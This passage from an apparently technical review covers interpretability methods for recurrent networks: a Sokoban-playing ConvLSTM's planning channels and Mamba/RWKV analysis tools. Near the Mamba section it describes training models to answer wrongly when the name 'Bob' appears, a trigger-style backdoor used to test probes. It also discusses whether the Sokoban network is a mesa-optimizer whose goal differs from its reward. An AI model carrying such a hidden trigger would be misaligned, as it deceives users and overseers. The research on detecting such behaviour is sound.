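|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The smallest networks repeated the sequence almost perfectly, yet linear methods alone would have found almost no trace of it in their state. Negative results from linear probes can therefore be seriously misleading. The larger networks had room to store each position in a separate part of the state, and their gates closed sharply at different steps to protect these parts. Whether a medical or video network has enough room to do this probably depends on both its size and how much it needs to remember.

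### Whether networks trained on the same task find the same solution

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a line attractor in almost every combination of design and data, and suggested that the mechanism might be universal. In one exception, a plain recurrent network trained on Yelp, the state oscillated. They analysed only the best-performing networks, so their results don't show how much networks of the same design vary between training runs.

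Other studies have found that networks trained on the same task can differ considerably. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports many solutions for each task it examined, which fell into a handful of types. In a two-unit network, the type depended on the random initial connections. Some differences became visible only when the networks had to extrapolate beyond their training conditions. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task developed different internal structures, although one feature of how they produced a slow rhythm was largely the same across runs. The paper recommends checking any proposed mechanism in several independently trained networks.

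Ordinary training seems to favour simple solutions. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) analyses a model that has to recall a stimulus, and finds that keeping the weights small and efficient leads to a recurrent matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix has the form uvᵀ, so that

$$W_{hh}h = u\,(v\cdot h)$$

Whatever the size of the state, the recurrent connections pass on only one number, v·h, in one direction, u. This makes the network easier to understand, but the task doesn't require it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes training networks with a penalty for resembling earlier ones. The penalty led to solutions that used neither fixed points nor slowly changing states, so fixed-point analysis would have missed how they worked.

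If one sentiment network has a line attractor, a good first guess is therefore that another does too. The guess is easy to check, since finding the second network's fixed points requires only its weights and some recorded states.

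## A Sokoban-playing convolutional-recurrent network examined in detail

The recurrent networks in the previous section mostly had little to store. Researchers have analyzed a convolutional-recurrent network that has to store much more, namely the routes along which it will push several boxes across a board. Their work is probably the most complete explanation of any convolutional-recurrent network.

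### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels in this research have four boxes, four targets and an 8-by-8 area inside a wall.

Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) in 2019. It consists of ConvLSTM layers, whose state is a stack of grids instead of a vector. The version that later researchers studied has three layers with 32 grids, or channels, each. Before every move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a "tick". The last layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, so the network makes nine layer updates in sequence before each move. A small fully connected network then turns the final state into a step up, down, left or right.

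The network learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries moves and training adjusts its weights to increase a reward. The reward is 1 for placing a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, minus 0.1 for every move. Unlike planning programs such as MuZero, the DRC has no separate model of the game for trying out moves in advance. Yet it rivalled those programs, and solved more levels when it could run for a few extra steps before moving. Guez and colleagues concluded that it plans, but they couldn't tell how from its behaviour alone.

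Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC with 1.29 million weights on 900,000 levels and released it. It solved 99.3 per cent of ordinary test levels, 76.6 per cent of medium ones and 42.8 per cent of hard ones. Letting the network compute for six steps at the start, while the player stood still, raised its success rate to 81.3 per cent on medium levels and 49.7 per cent on hard ones.

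### A plan that a probe can read

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict, for each square, which direction a box will next move from there, if at all. The probe used only the network's state at that square. Its F1 score was 86.4 per cent on hard levels, and it predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. A similar probe for the player's movements scored 72.3 per cent. Both scores exclude the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming.

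To test whether the network uses this information, they changed the state h at a single square to

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)$$

where p contains the probe's weights for a new direction and α is the score they wanted the probe to give it. This is the smallest change to h that raises the score to α. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

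The box moved in the chosen direction in 49.3 per cent of cases. A more lenient measure, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without leading to an obvious dead end, gives 82.5 per cent. Many of the failures may have occurred because changing one square leaves the old route in place on its neighbours. For the player's movements, the two figures were only 7.1 and 20.7 per cent, although the probe could read those movements fairly well. A high probe score therefore did not reliably indicate how much the network's moves depended on what the probe had found.

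### Walking in circles

The player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They suspected that cycles give the network time to complete its plan before it makes an irreversible push.

Several results support this. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 score was 51 per cent at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 per cent at the same point in other levels, and then rose faster during the cycle than elsewhere. Making the player wait six steps at the start of a level eliminated about three quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the player followed the original path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

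The best evidence comes from changing the training. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks that could also stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more often the networks stood still, while the total number of steps spent standing still or circling stayed about the same. Some cycles are probably accidental, but training evidently favours a delay.

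A saliency map would help little here, because no object on the board explains the circle. A probe trained to detect whether the player was in a cycle also did poorly, so the network may pace without any clear internal signal that it is pacing.

### How routes form and change

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC of the same design and asked where in the state the plan is stored. They compared probes that read one position of the state with probes that read a 3-by-3 block, and trained the same probes on the board itself as a baseline. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the four directions and "never", using the second layer.

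| What the probe predicts | State, one position | State, 3 by 3 | Board, one square | Board, 3 by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Direction from which the player arrives | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The neighbouring positions add little, so the network stores most of the plan for a square at the matching position in its state. The probes scored low on the board itself, which shows that they weren't working out the plan on their own. That would be difficult anyway for a probe with 160 weights.

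Bush and colleagues then drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board after every tick. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. Some routes later disappeared. In one level, the first route ran through a corridor, but the player couldn't have got behind the box to push it that way, and a longer route replaced it. In others, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and then one route switched to a different target.

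When the researchers put a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network sometimes used the shortcut and sometimes kept the old route.

These are selected examples from levels designed to make the plans easy to see. A more systematic test used levels with a box at the far end of a corridor and a target at its entrance. Pushing the nearest box onto that target blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. This would be expected if a route has to grow back from the far end a few squares per step before it can affect the first push.

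To test whether the plans determine the moves, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long solution. They rotated and reflected these levels to make 200 of each type. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the state along the short route, and its weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, with those of random probes of similar size.

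| Layer changed | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained probes did much better in every layer. But the random probes succeeded in about 30 per cent of cases in five of the six comparisons, so just disturbing the state along the short route is sometimes enough. The levels were also simple, so the 49.3 per cent that Taufeeque and colleagues obtained by changing single squares on hard levels is a more realistic estimate of how precisely probes can control the network.

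### Channels that hold the routes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected each of the 96 channels in the network released in 2024 and found that probes were unnecessary. In many channels, a high value at a square means that a box on that square will move in one particular direction. They call these path channels, and also use the term for channels that do the same for the player or combine several directions.

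| Group | Channels |
|---|---|
| Box movements in one direction | 20 |
| Player movements in one direction | 10 |
| Movements in several directions | 29 |
| Next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No label | 21 |

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, while others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both if two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel holds the later push until the first box has passed, and then the short-term channel holds it.

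Changing the channels directly worked better than changing the state through probes. Taufeeque and colleagues made the network choose a different move in 86.3 per cent of cases using the box channels, compared with 82.5 per cent for the box probe on the lenient measure. The player's channels worked in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for the player's probe. The researchers suggest that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

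### How the weights extend a route

A convolutional weight connects a square to a neighbour at a fixed distance and direction, so the weights between path channels can represent movement. Let R be the channel for pushing a box right and D the channel for pushing it down, with rows i counted from the top and columns j from the left. Leaving out the gates and the other directions, the update resembles

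$$R'_{ij} = \phi\big(a\,R_{i,j-1} + a\,R_{i,j+1} + b\,D_{i-1,j} - c\,D_{ij} + e_{ij}\big)$$

where φ is a squashing function, a, b and c are positive weights, and e_ij is a signal from the board.

The signal e_ij starts routes near boxes and targets and is negative at walls. The term with R_{i,j−1} extends a route forwards, because a box pushed right from the previous square arrives at this one and can continue. The term with R_{i,j+1} extends a route backwards from a target. The term with D_{i−1,j} lets a box that arrives from above turn right. Since b is smaller than a, routes tend to continue straight until something stops them. Because routes extend from both ends, a gap of 12 squares closes after about 6 updates instead of 12.

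The same weights can remove a route that leads to a dead end. When a route reaches a wall, the negative value there spreads back along it square by square, which weakens the route and lets an alternative grow. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative values positive. This stopped the neighbouring part of the route from weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9 per cent for short-term channels, where negative values also have other functions.

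If two routes leave the same square in different directions, the term −c D_ij makes them suppress each other, and soon only the stronger one remains. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

### Whether this counts as search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network doesn't search. They defined search as generating several plans, predicting how good each would be and choosing the best, and they found no separate value for each plan. Bush and colleagues thought the network does search, because routes form, compete and change.

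The weights help explain the disagreement. Competing routes do exist side by side, but the network seems to choose between them by the strength of their activations where they meet, without calculating a value for each complete route. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes in its state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes lacked two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The network usually finds short routes only because they tend to be completed first.

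Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They note that the reward penalizes every move, while the activations in the path channels don't reflect the length of a route. This is weak evidence that the network's goal differs from the reward, since the network still tends to take short routes in ordinary levels.

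### Repairing a failure on larger boards

The convolutional part of the DRC can run on a board of any size, but the fully connected part at the end can't. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with a small probe that predicted the same move 77.9 per cent of the time on medium levels. The network then solved some boards much larger than the 10 by 10 boards they had trained it on. But it failed on every zigzag level larger than 15 by 15, no matter how long it waited.

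The reason was visible in the path channels, where activations on large boards faded as routes grew longer, and routes rarely extended beyond 10 to 15 squares. If each one-square extension kept 85 per cent of the activation, for example, only 9 per cent would remain after 15 squares.

The 2025 study multiplied the weights that update the state by 1.2. In the example, each extension would then keep 102 per cent, so the route would no longer fade. The network could now solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. It could also solve a level with a dead end at 40 by 40, having previously failed at 30 by 30. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the detailed account gives 1.2 and reports that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and the network couldn't backtrack.

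This is an unusually strong test of an explanation because the researchers identified a specific cause of failure in the weights and corrected the failure by changing those weights, without further training. But routes fade again on even larger boards.

### How much of the network is explained

Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 75 of the 96 channels. To check how much the labels matter, they erased what a group of channels had kept from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from a single observation. Erasing this information from all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Erasing it from the 37 other channels lowered the rate by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen path channels. The path channels therefore hold most of the long-term information.

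The labels also vary in quality. The researchers tried to predict each channel's values from the positions of objects and the future movements of the boxes and the player. The average correlation was 0.66 for box channels and 0.48 for channels that combine directions, compared with 0.40 for channels without a label. Many labels for combined channels are therefore only rough descriptions.

The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues don't know what triggers the switch. Moving the player by one square can also change the route the network chooses, for no apparent reason.

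The mechanism seems fairly stable. The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting points and found that all four had path channels and weights that extend routes. But all these networks had the same design and played the same game. The three studies also share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, so they aren't fully independent.

The DRC is not a very typical LSTM. Replacing its memory cells with their average values at the start of every step lowered the solve rate by only 21 per cent, and doing the same to the forget gates lowered it by 3 per cent. Without its hidden state, the network solved no levels. Most of the plan therefore passes from step to step through the hidden state and the convolutional weights. The success of this research is weaker evidence that LSTMs that keep information in gated cells for hundreds of steps can be explained in the same way.

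### Why the grid made the difference

Every value in the DRC's state corresponds to a position on the board, so a researcher can overlay a channel on the board and compare it with where the boxes later go. An ordinary hidden state doesn't allow this.

The grid also reduces how much there is to explain. On a 10 by 10 board, one layer's hidden state has 3,200 values, but these form only 32 channels. An ordinary LSTM of the same size would need about 10.2 million weights to compute one gate from the previous hidden state, while the ConvLSTM needs 9,216. The ConvLSTM applies the same weights at every square, so an explanation of how a route extends to the right holds almost everywhere on the board.

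Information moves sideways in a ConvLSTM, which complicates heat maps, but here that movement became part of the explanation because the researchers could read its direction from the weights. However, many channels were shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and the researchers had to measure and correct these shifts first.

A comparison in the 2024 study suggests that the layout matters more than recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a purely convolutional network on Sokoban, and a probe read future box movements from it with an F1 score of 84.5 per cent. This network carries no state forward, so it must recompute its plan at every step. Recurrence let the DRC improve its plan over time without making the plan much harder to read.

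Sokoban suits this approach especially well because the board stays still, everything relevant is visible, and a push affects only nearby squares. In a video with a moving camera, the same position in the state would correspond to different objects from one frame to the next. A network's individual channels also need not have clear meanings. Taufeeque and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders, a common tool for separating mixed features in language models, on the Sokoban network. All the interpretable features they found were already present in single channels, but other networks may mix their features much more.

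### Networks whose state is a plain vector

Most of the video and captioning networks described earlier have an LSTM whose state is a plain vector. Such an LSTM could also store a plan, but the plan would be harder to find. Bush and colleagues could use the same 160-weight probe at every position. If the 2,048 values in one layer's cell state formed a plain vector, each of the 64 squares would need its own probe to read all of them, for a total of about 655,000 weights. It would then be harder to rule out that the probes had learned to work out the plan themselves.

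The weights of an ordinary LSTM would also be harder to interpret. In the DRC, a weight to the left of a filter's centre carries information one square to the right, whereas interpreting a weight between two LSTM units requires first finding out what both units represent.

Some of the methods would still work. Researchers can train probes on any state and intervene on what they find, and they can retrain a network with different rewards, as in the experiment on pacing. None of this requires a heat map, and Bush and colleagues deliberately avoided attribution methods because people can interpret the results subjectively. But researchers using a probe have to decide in advance what to look for, whereas those who inspected the DRC's channels could see the routes directly.

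Designers of new networks could keep the grid by using a ConvLSTM instead of reducing each frame to a vector. This seems most promising for data such as radar maps, where each position in the state corresponds to a fixed place on the ground. It would help less with a single heart trace, because the recurrent part already processes the signal along its only axis, time.

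## Experiments on Mamba, RWKV and other new recurrent language models

Transformers compare every position in a text with every other, so the computation they need grows with the square of the text's length. Since 2023, researchers have returned to recurrence, training large language models whose computation grows only in proportion to length. The best known are Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV. By then, researchers had used transformers to develop most tools for studying language models, so they can use the new models to test whether those tools depend on the architecture.

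### How Mamba and RWKV update their state

A Mamba layer runs a separate small recurrence for each channel of its input. For one channel with inputs x_t, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, write the update as

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$
$$\bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad \bar B_t = \Delta_t B_t$$

A is a diagonal matrix of learned negative numbers, so each value in the state is multiplied at every step by its own factor between 0 and 1. The layer computes B_t, C_t and the step size Δ_t from the current input. The step size acts as both a forget gate and an input gate. If an entry of A is −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90 per cent of the old value, while a step size of 2 keeps 14 per cent and gives the new input 20 times as much weight.

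A Mamba block is a small network that combines convolutional and recurrent parts. A short convolution first mixes each token (a word or word piece) with the few tokens before it. The recurrence then processes the result, and its output is multiplied by a gate computed from the block's input.

In an LSTM the gates depend on the previous hidden state. Mamba computes its coefficients from the input alone, and once it has them, the update is linear. This lets a computer process all positions in parallel during training. It also means that each output is exactly a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

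$$y_i = \sum_{j\le i} \alpha_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\bar A_k\Big)\bar B_j$$

A Mamba layer's state update is the leaky sum from the earlier section, with a forgetting factor that changes at every step. Under the same inputs, any two states converge, so a single Mamba layer can't act as a latch.

However, the sum is exact only for the coefficients that the actual input produced, and replacing a token also changes its step size. A token with a large step size may matter mainly because it erases what came before, but α_ij measures only what the token adds.

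RWKV, short for Receptance-Weighted Key Value, also has a linear recurrence. In version 4, each channel computes a weighted average over all tokens so far. A token's weight depends on its key, a number computed from the token, and shrinks by a fixed learned factor at every later step. The network needs to store only two running sums, the numerator and denominator of this average. A gate then multiplies the result. RWKV mixes each token with the one just before it, where Mamba uses a convolution. Version 5 replaces the state vector with matrices.

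### Steering and reading predictions between layers

In both transformers and these recurrent models, each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three tools that act on this stream.

Steering pushes a model towards or away from a behaviour, such as making up facts. Paulo and colleagues used pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in whether the chosen answer showed the behaviour. They averaged the difference in activations between the prompts in each pair and added a multiple of this average to the residual stream. They tested this on a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights and on BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM,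 and barely affected some behaviours, such as flattering the user. These results are best cases for both models, because they come from the layer where steering had the largest effect.

They also steered the recurrent state directly. This worked, but steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changes to the stream already reach the state. A change to the state also persists, so they didn't have to repeat it at every token, as they would with an ordinary steering vector. When they changed an RWKV model's state once, just before its response, it told a story in French.

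The second tool, the tuned lens, uses a linear map trained for each layer to predict the next token from the residual stream. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lens mostly repeated the input, which Paulo and colleagues attribute to Mamba using the same matrix to encode and decode tokens.

For the third test, they trained models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They then trained linear probes on easy questions with the name "Alice" and tested whether the probes could find the correct answers to hard "Bob" questions. With logistic regression, the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the tasks, was 0.76 for Mamba and 0.69 for BTLM. For Mamba, it ranged from 0.97 on sentiment to 0.46 on modular arithmetic, where the model itself reached only 0.59 on hard "Alice" questions.

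The good results are not very surprising, since all three tools need only a residual stream. Apart from the steering experiment, they also reveal little about what the recurrent state contains.

### Attention matrices for networks without attention

The coefficients α_ij form a table of how much each position draws on each earlier one, much like a transformer's attention matrix. Ali and colleagues used these tables to apply explanation methods designed for transformers. One difficulty is the number of tables, because each channel has its own. In an example from *LaTIM* (2025), a Mamba model with 48 layers of 1,024 channels produces 49,152 tables for a single text. *LaTIM* aims for one score per pair of tokens instead. Ali and colleagues average over channels, but the coefficients can be negative, so channels with opposite effects may cancel out.

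Their table also covers only the recurrence. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, included the rest of the block by writing each part as a matrix:

$$H = W\,\hat\alpha\,Z\,M$$

M contains shifted copies of the convolution's filter, Z the values of the activation function, α̂ the recurrence and W the gate. They wrote similar formulas for RWKV and for Griffin, another recurrent design.

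The full formula was tested on a Mamba model that classifies photographs. Masking the most relevant pixels first gave an area under the accuracy curve of 11.4, compared with 16.6 for the earlier version (lower is better). Masking the least relevant first gave 51.3, compared with 39.6 (higher is better). In a separate test of how well the maps separated objects from the background, the full formula labelled 79.6 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 72.4 per cent for the recurrence alone and 70.0 per cent for everything except the convolution.

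The second test measures plausibility, but the masking test supports the same conclusion. An explanation that covered only the recurrent part was clearly worse, even in a block with a very short convolution. The earlier objections to attention weights as explanations still apply.

### New rules for relevance propagation

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found three steps in a Mamba block where Gradient × Input, their starting point for LRP, fails to preserve the total relevance.

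The first is the activation function, SiLU, which multiplies a value x by its sigmoid. At x = 1 the output is 0.73, but Gradient × Input gives a score of 0.93. At x = −1 the output is −0.27, but the score is only −0.07. Treating the sigmoid as a constant in the backward pass makes the score equal the output in both cases.

The second is the recurrence. Its coefficients depend on the input, so Gradient × Input assigns relevance to them as well as to the content. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat the coefficients as constants, which amounts to the signal-take-all rule. The third is the gate at the end of the block, where Gradient × Input doubles the relevance. There they use the half rule instead, which did better in their tests than treating one factor as constant.

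To measure faithfulness, they gradually erased the input, once starting with the least relevant parts and once with the most relevant. The score is the difference between the areas under the two output curves, and a higher score is better.

| Method | Medical biographies, Mamba 2.8B | Photographs, Vision Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 7.08 | 4.72 |
| Attribution from implicit attention (Ali and colleagues) | 5.33 | 2.68 |
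| LRP without the new rules | 5.31 | 2.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| Gradient × Input | −1.43 | −0.02 |
| Random | −0.04 | 0.00 |

On photographs, the score fell from 4.72 to 0.14 without the rule for the recurrence, to 4.02 without the rule for the gate, and to 4.62 without the rule for SiLU. This is good evidence that recurrence can ruin an attribution method and that the repair can be simple. MambaLRP takes one forward and one backward pass. The comparison doesn't include the extended attention matrices of Wolf and colleagues, so it doesn't show which approach is better. Like signal-take-all in an LSTM, MambaLRP assigns no relevance to a token whose only role in the recurrence is to set the coefficients.

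### Cutting connections between tokens

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, intervened on the implicit attention matrix. They set chosen entries to zero in nine consecutive layers at a time, so that the recurrence in those layers could no longer pass information from an earlier token to a later one. They then measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They used 672 facts, such as which company owns Beats Music, that all the tested models completed correctly.

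In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and the transformer GPT-2, cutting the connection from the subject ("Beats Music") to the last token lowered the probability most when done in the later middle layers. GPT-2 depended on the words for the relation ("is owned by") in its first layers, while the Mamba models depended on them only in later layers.

Endy and colleagues then cut the subject's connections for only the slowest-fading third of features. This had nearly the same effect as cutting them for all features, while cutting them for the fastest-fading third had little effect. Features that fade within a few tokens could hardly have carried the subject to the end of the sentence, so the result mostly confirms that the decay rates mean what the equations suggest.

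Cutting the last token's connection to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. This result remains unexplained. Removing information would not easily explain such an increase, so the cut probably disturbs the computation in some other way, which is a reason for caution about the other knockouts too.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

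A circuit is a set of parts in a network that together carry out a computation. Researchers often look for one by selecting the units that respond most strongly to something. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) tested whether this method identifies a unique set in Mamba.

Jiang and Zhang studied the step size Δ, which is unusually large at line breaks and at the marker that opens a text. In Mamba-1 each channel has its own step size, while in Mamba-2 all the channels in a group, called a head, share one. They selected two sets of heads. Set A contained heads whose step size responded to the opening marker but not to the other kinds of token they tested, and Set B contained the heads with the highest activations. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set had about 250 heads, and only 13 belonged to both.

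They suppressed the output of each set and measured how much more the model's loss rose than when they suppressed random sets of the same size. The table gives the results in nats. A rise of 1 nat means the probability of the correct token typically falls to about 37 per cent of its earlier value.

| Model and tokens predicted | A | B | A without shared heads | B without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
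| 1.3B, first eight after the marker | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, first eight after the marker | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Someone who found only one of these sets could easily have reported it as the circuit. But the case for two separate circuits is weaker than the first two columns suggest, because the last two columns show that both sets keep a positive effect without the shared heads only for line breaks in the larger model. In the other three rows, one of the sets loses its effect. The table does show that the shared heads never account for everything.

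The step size was also a poor guide to what the heads do. Altering it in set A changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the output of the same heads raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The intervention may explain part of the difference, because it didn't remove a learned constant in Mamba-2, so the step size never fell to zero.

The heads nevertheless affect behaviour. The larger Mamba-2 model retrieved a fact hidden in a text of 1,024 tokens in all 30 trials, but failed in every trial after Jiang and Zhang suppressed the heads in set A. Suppressing other heads with similarly strong activations left retrieval intact.

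They suspect that sharing one step size across a head spreads the effect over several overlapping sets of channels. In Mamba-1, where each channel has its own step size, the selected channels did account for the effect. But the models also differ in other ways, so this explanation isn't certain. They recommend selecting a second set by a different method and suppressing the parts that the two sets don't share, which takes only two extra runs.

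### Looking for usable concepts in the recurrent state

To name the country north of the US state that has the Space Needle, a model first has to work out which state that is. Earlier researchers argued that transformers hold such intermediate concepts in a "global workspace", a common format that many later computations can use. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) looked for such a workspace in three generations of Mamba, in both the residual stream h and the recurrent state s.

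They used the Jacobian lens, which averages derivatives over 1,000 prompts:

$$J^h = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial h_t}\Big], \qquad J^s = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_t}\Big]$$

Z is the sum of the final layer's vectors over the positions in a prompt. Multiplying a state by J^s converts it into the final layer's format, and the model's output layer then ranks words by how closely they match the result. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well this method recovered known intermediate concepts from Mamba-2 in five of the six kinds of task. As a control, Wang and Reid scrambled the order of the values in the state.

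| Task | Residual stream | State | Both | Both, state scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

The state contains a good deal of information that the residual stream doesn't show. But adding a scrambled state also beat using the residual stream alone on four of these tasks, so some of the gain, and most of it for poetry, doesn't come from the state's content.

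In the Space Needle example, "Seattle" stayed the top-ranked word in one layer's state from the landmark's name to the end of the prompt. Partway through the prompt, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer of the residual stream, then returned at the end. In another example, the intermediate concept appeared only in the residual stream, so the state doesn't always hold it.

To test whether the model uses these concepts, Wang and Reid exchanged one for another in both places. The new concept was then among Mamba-2's five most likely next words in 114 of 335 trials. A second method, which always pushes towards the new concept, raised this to 333. Getting the models to use the new concept to answer a question was much harder. If a question requires the language of a country and the edit changes Brazil to Mexico, the model should answer "Spanish". The exchange produced the required answer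 in only 7 of 90 trials, and the second method often made models output the new concept itself ("Mexico"). Mamba-2 answered only 25 of the 90 original questions correctly, so a high success rate was unlikely. In Mamba-3, the second method produced the required answer in 16 trials when applied to the state alone, and in none when applied to both the state and the residual stream.

The evidence that the state stores readable concepts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that later computations can use them freely, as a workspace requires.

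### Which tools transferred, and the problem of hybrids

Steering, the tuned lens and linear probes worked on the new models with almost no change. Methods that pass relevance back through the recurrence, or cut connections inside it, needed new formulas, which were fairly easy to derive because the update is linear. Jiang and Zhang's results suggest that locating a circuit may need additional checks.

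The new tools also arrived quickly. Mamba appeared in December 2023, and researchers had published implicit attention, the transfer tests and MambaLRP by the following June, whereas LRP for LSTMs came 20 years after the LSTM. This supports the idea that explanation methods advance faster when many groups can study the same pretrained networks, although far more people were working on explanation in 2024 than in the years after 1997.

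Hybrids, which combine recurrent and attention layers, are harder to explain because they have two kinds of memory. The recurrent layers carry a state, and the attention layers keep a cache with separate entries for earlier tokens. Paulo and colleagues excluded a hybrid from their tests, as did Jiang and Zhang. Wolf and colleagues' formula for Griffin leaves out the model's attention layers.

Wang and Reid included a hybrid, Nemotron 3.5. When they inserted a concept into its state and prompted it to name the concept, it did so in 93 of 99 trials, compared with 4 of 99 for Mamba-2. But they didn't examine the cache, so if a concept fades from the state, their lens can't show whether the model has lost it or can still retrieve it through attention. Masking only the state or only the cache could also mislead if both hold the same fact. An experiment would have to remove the fact from the state,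 from the cache and from both, and compare the results.
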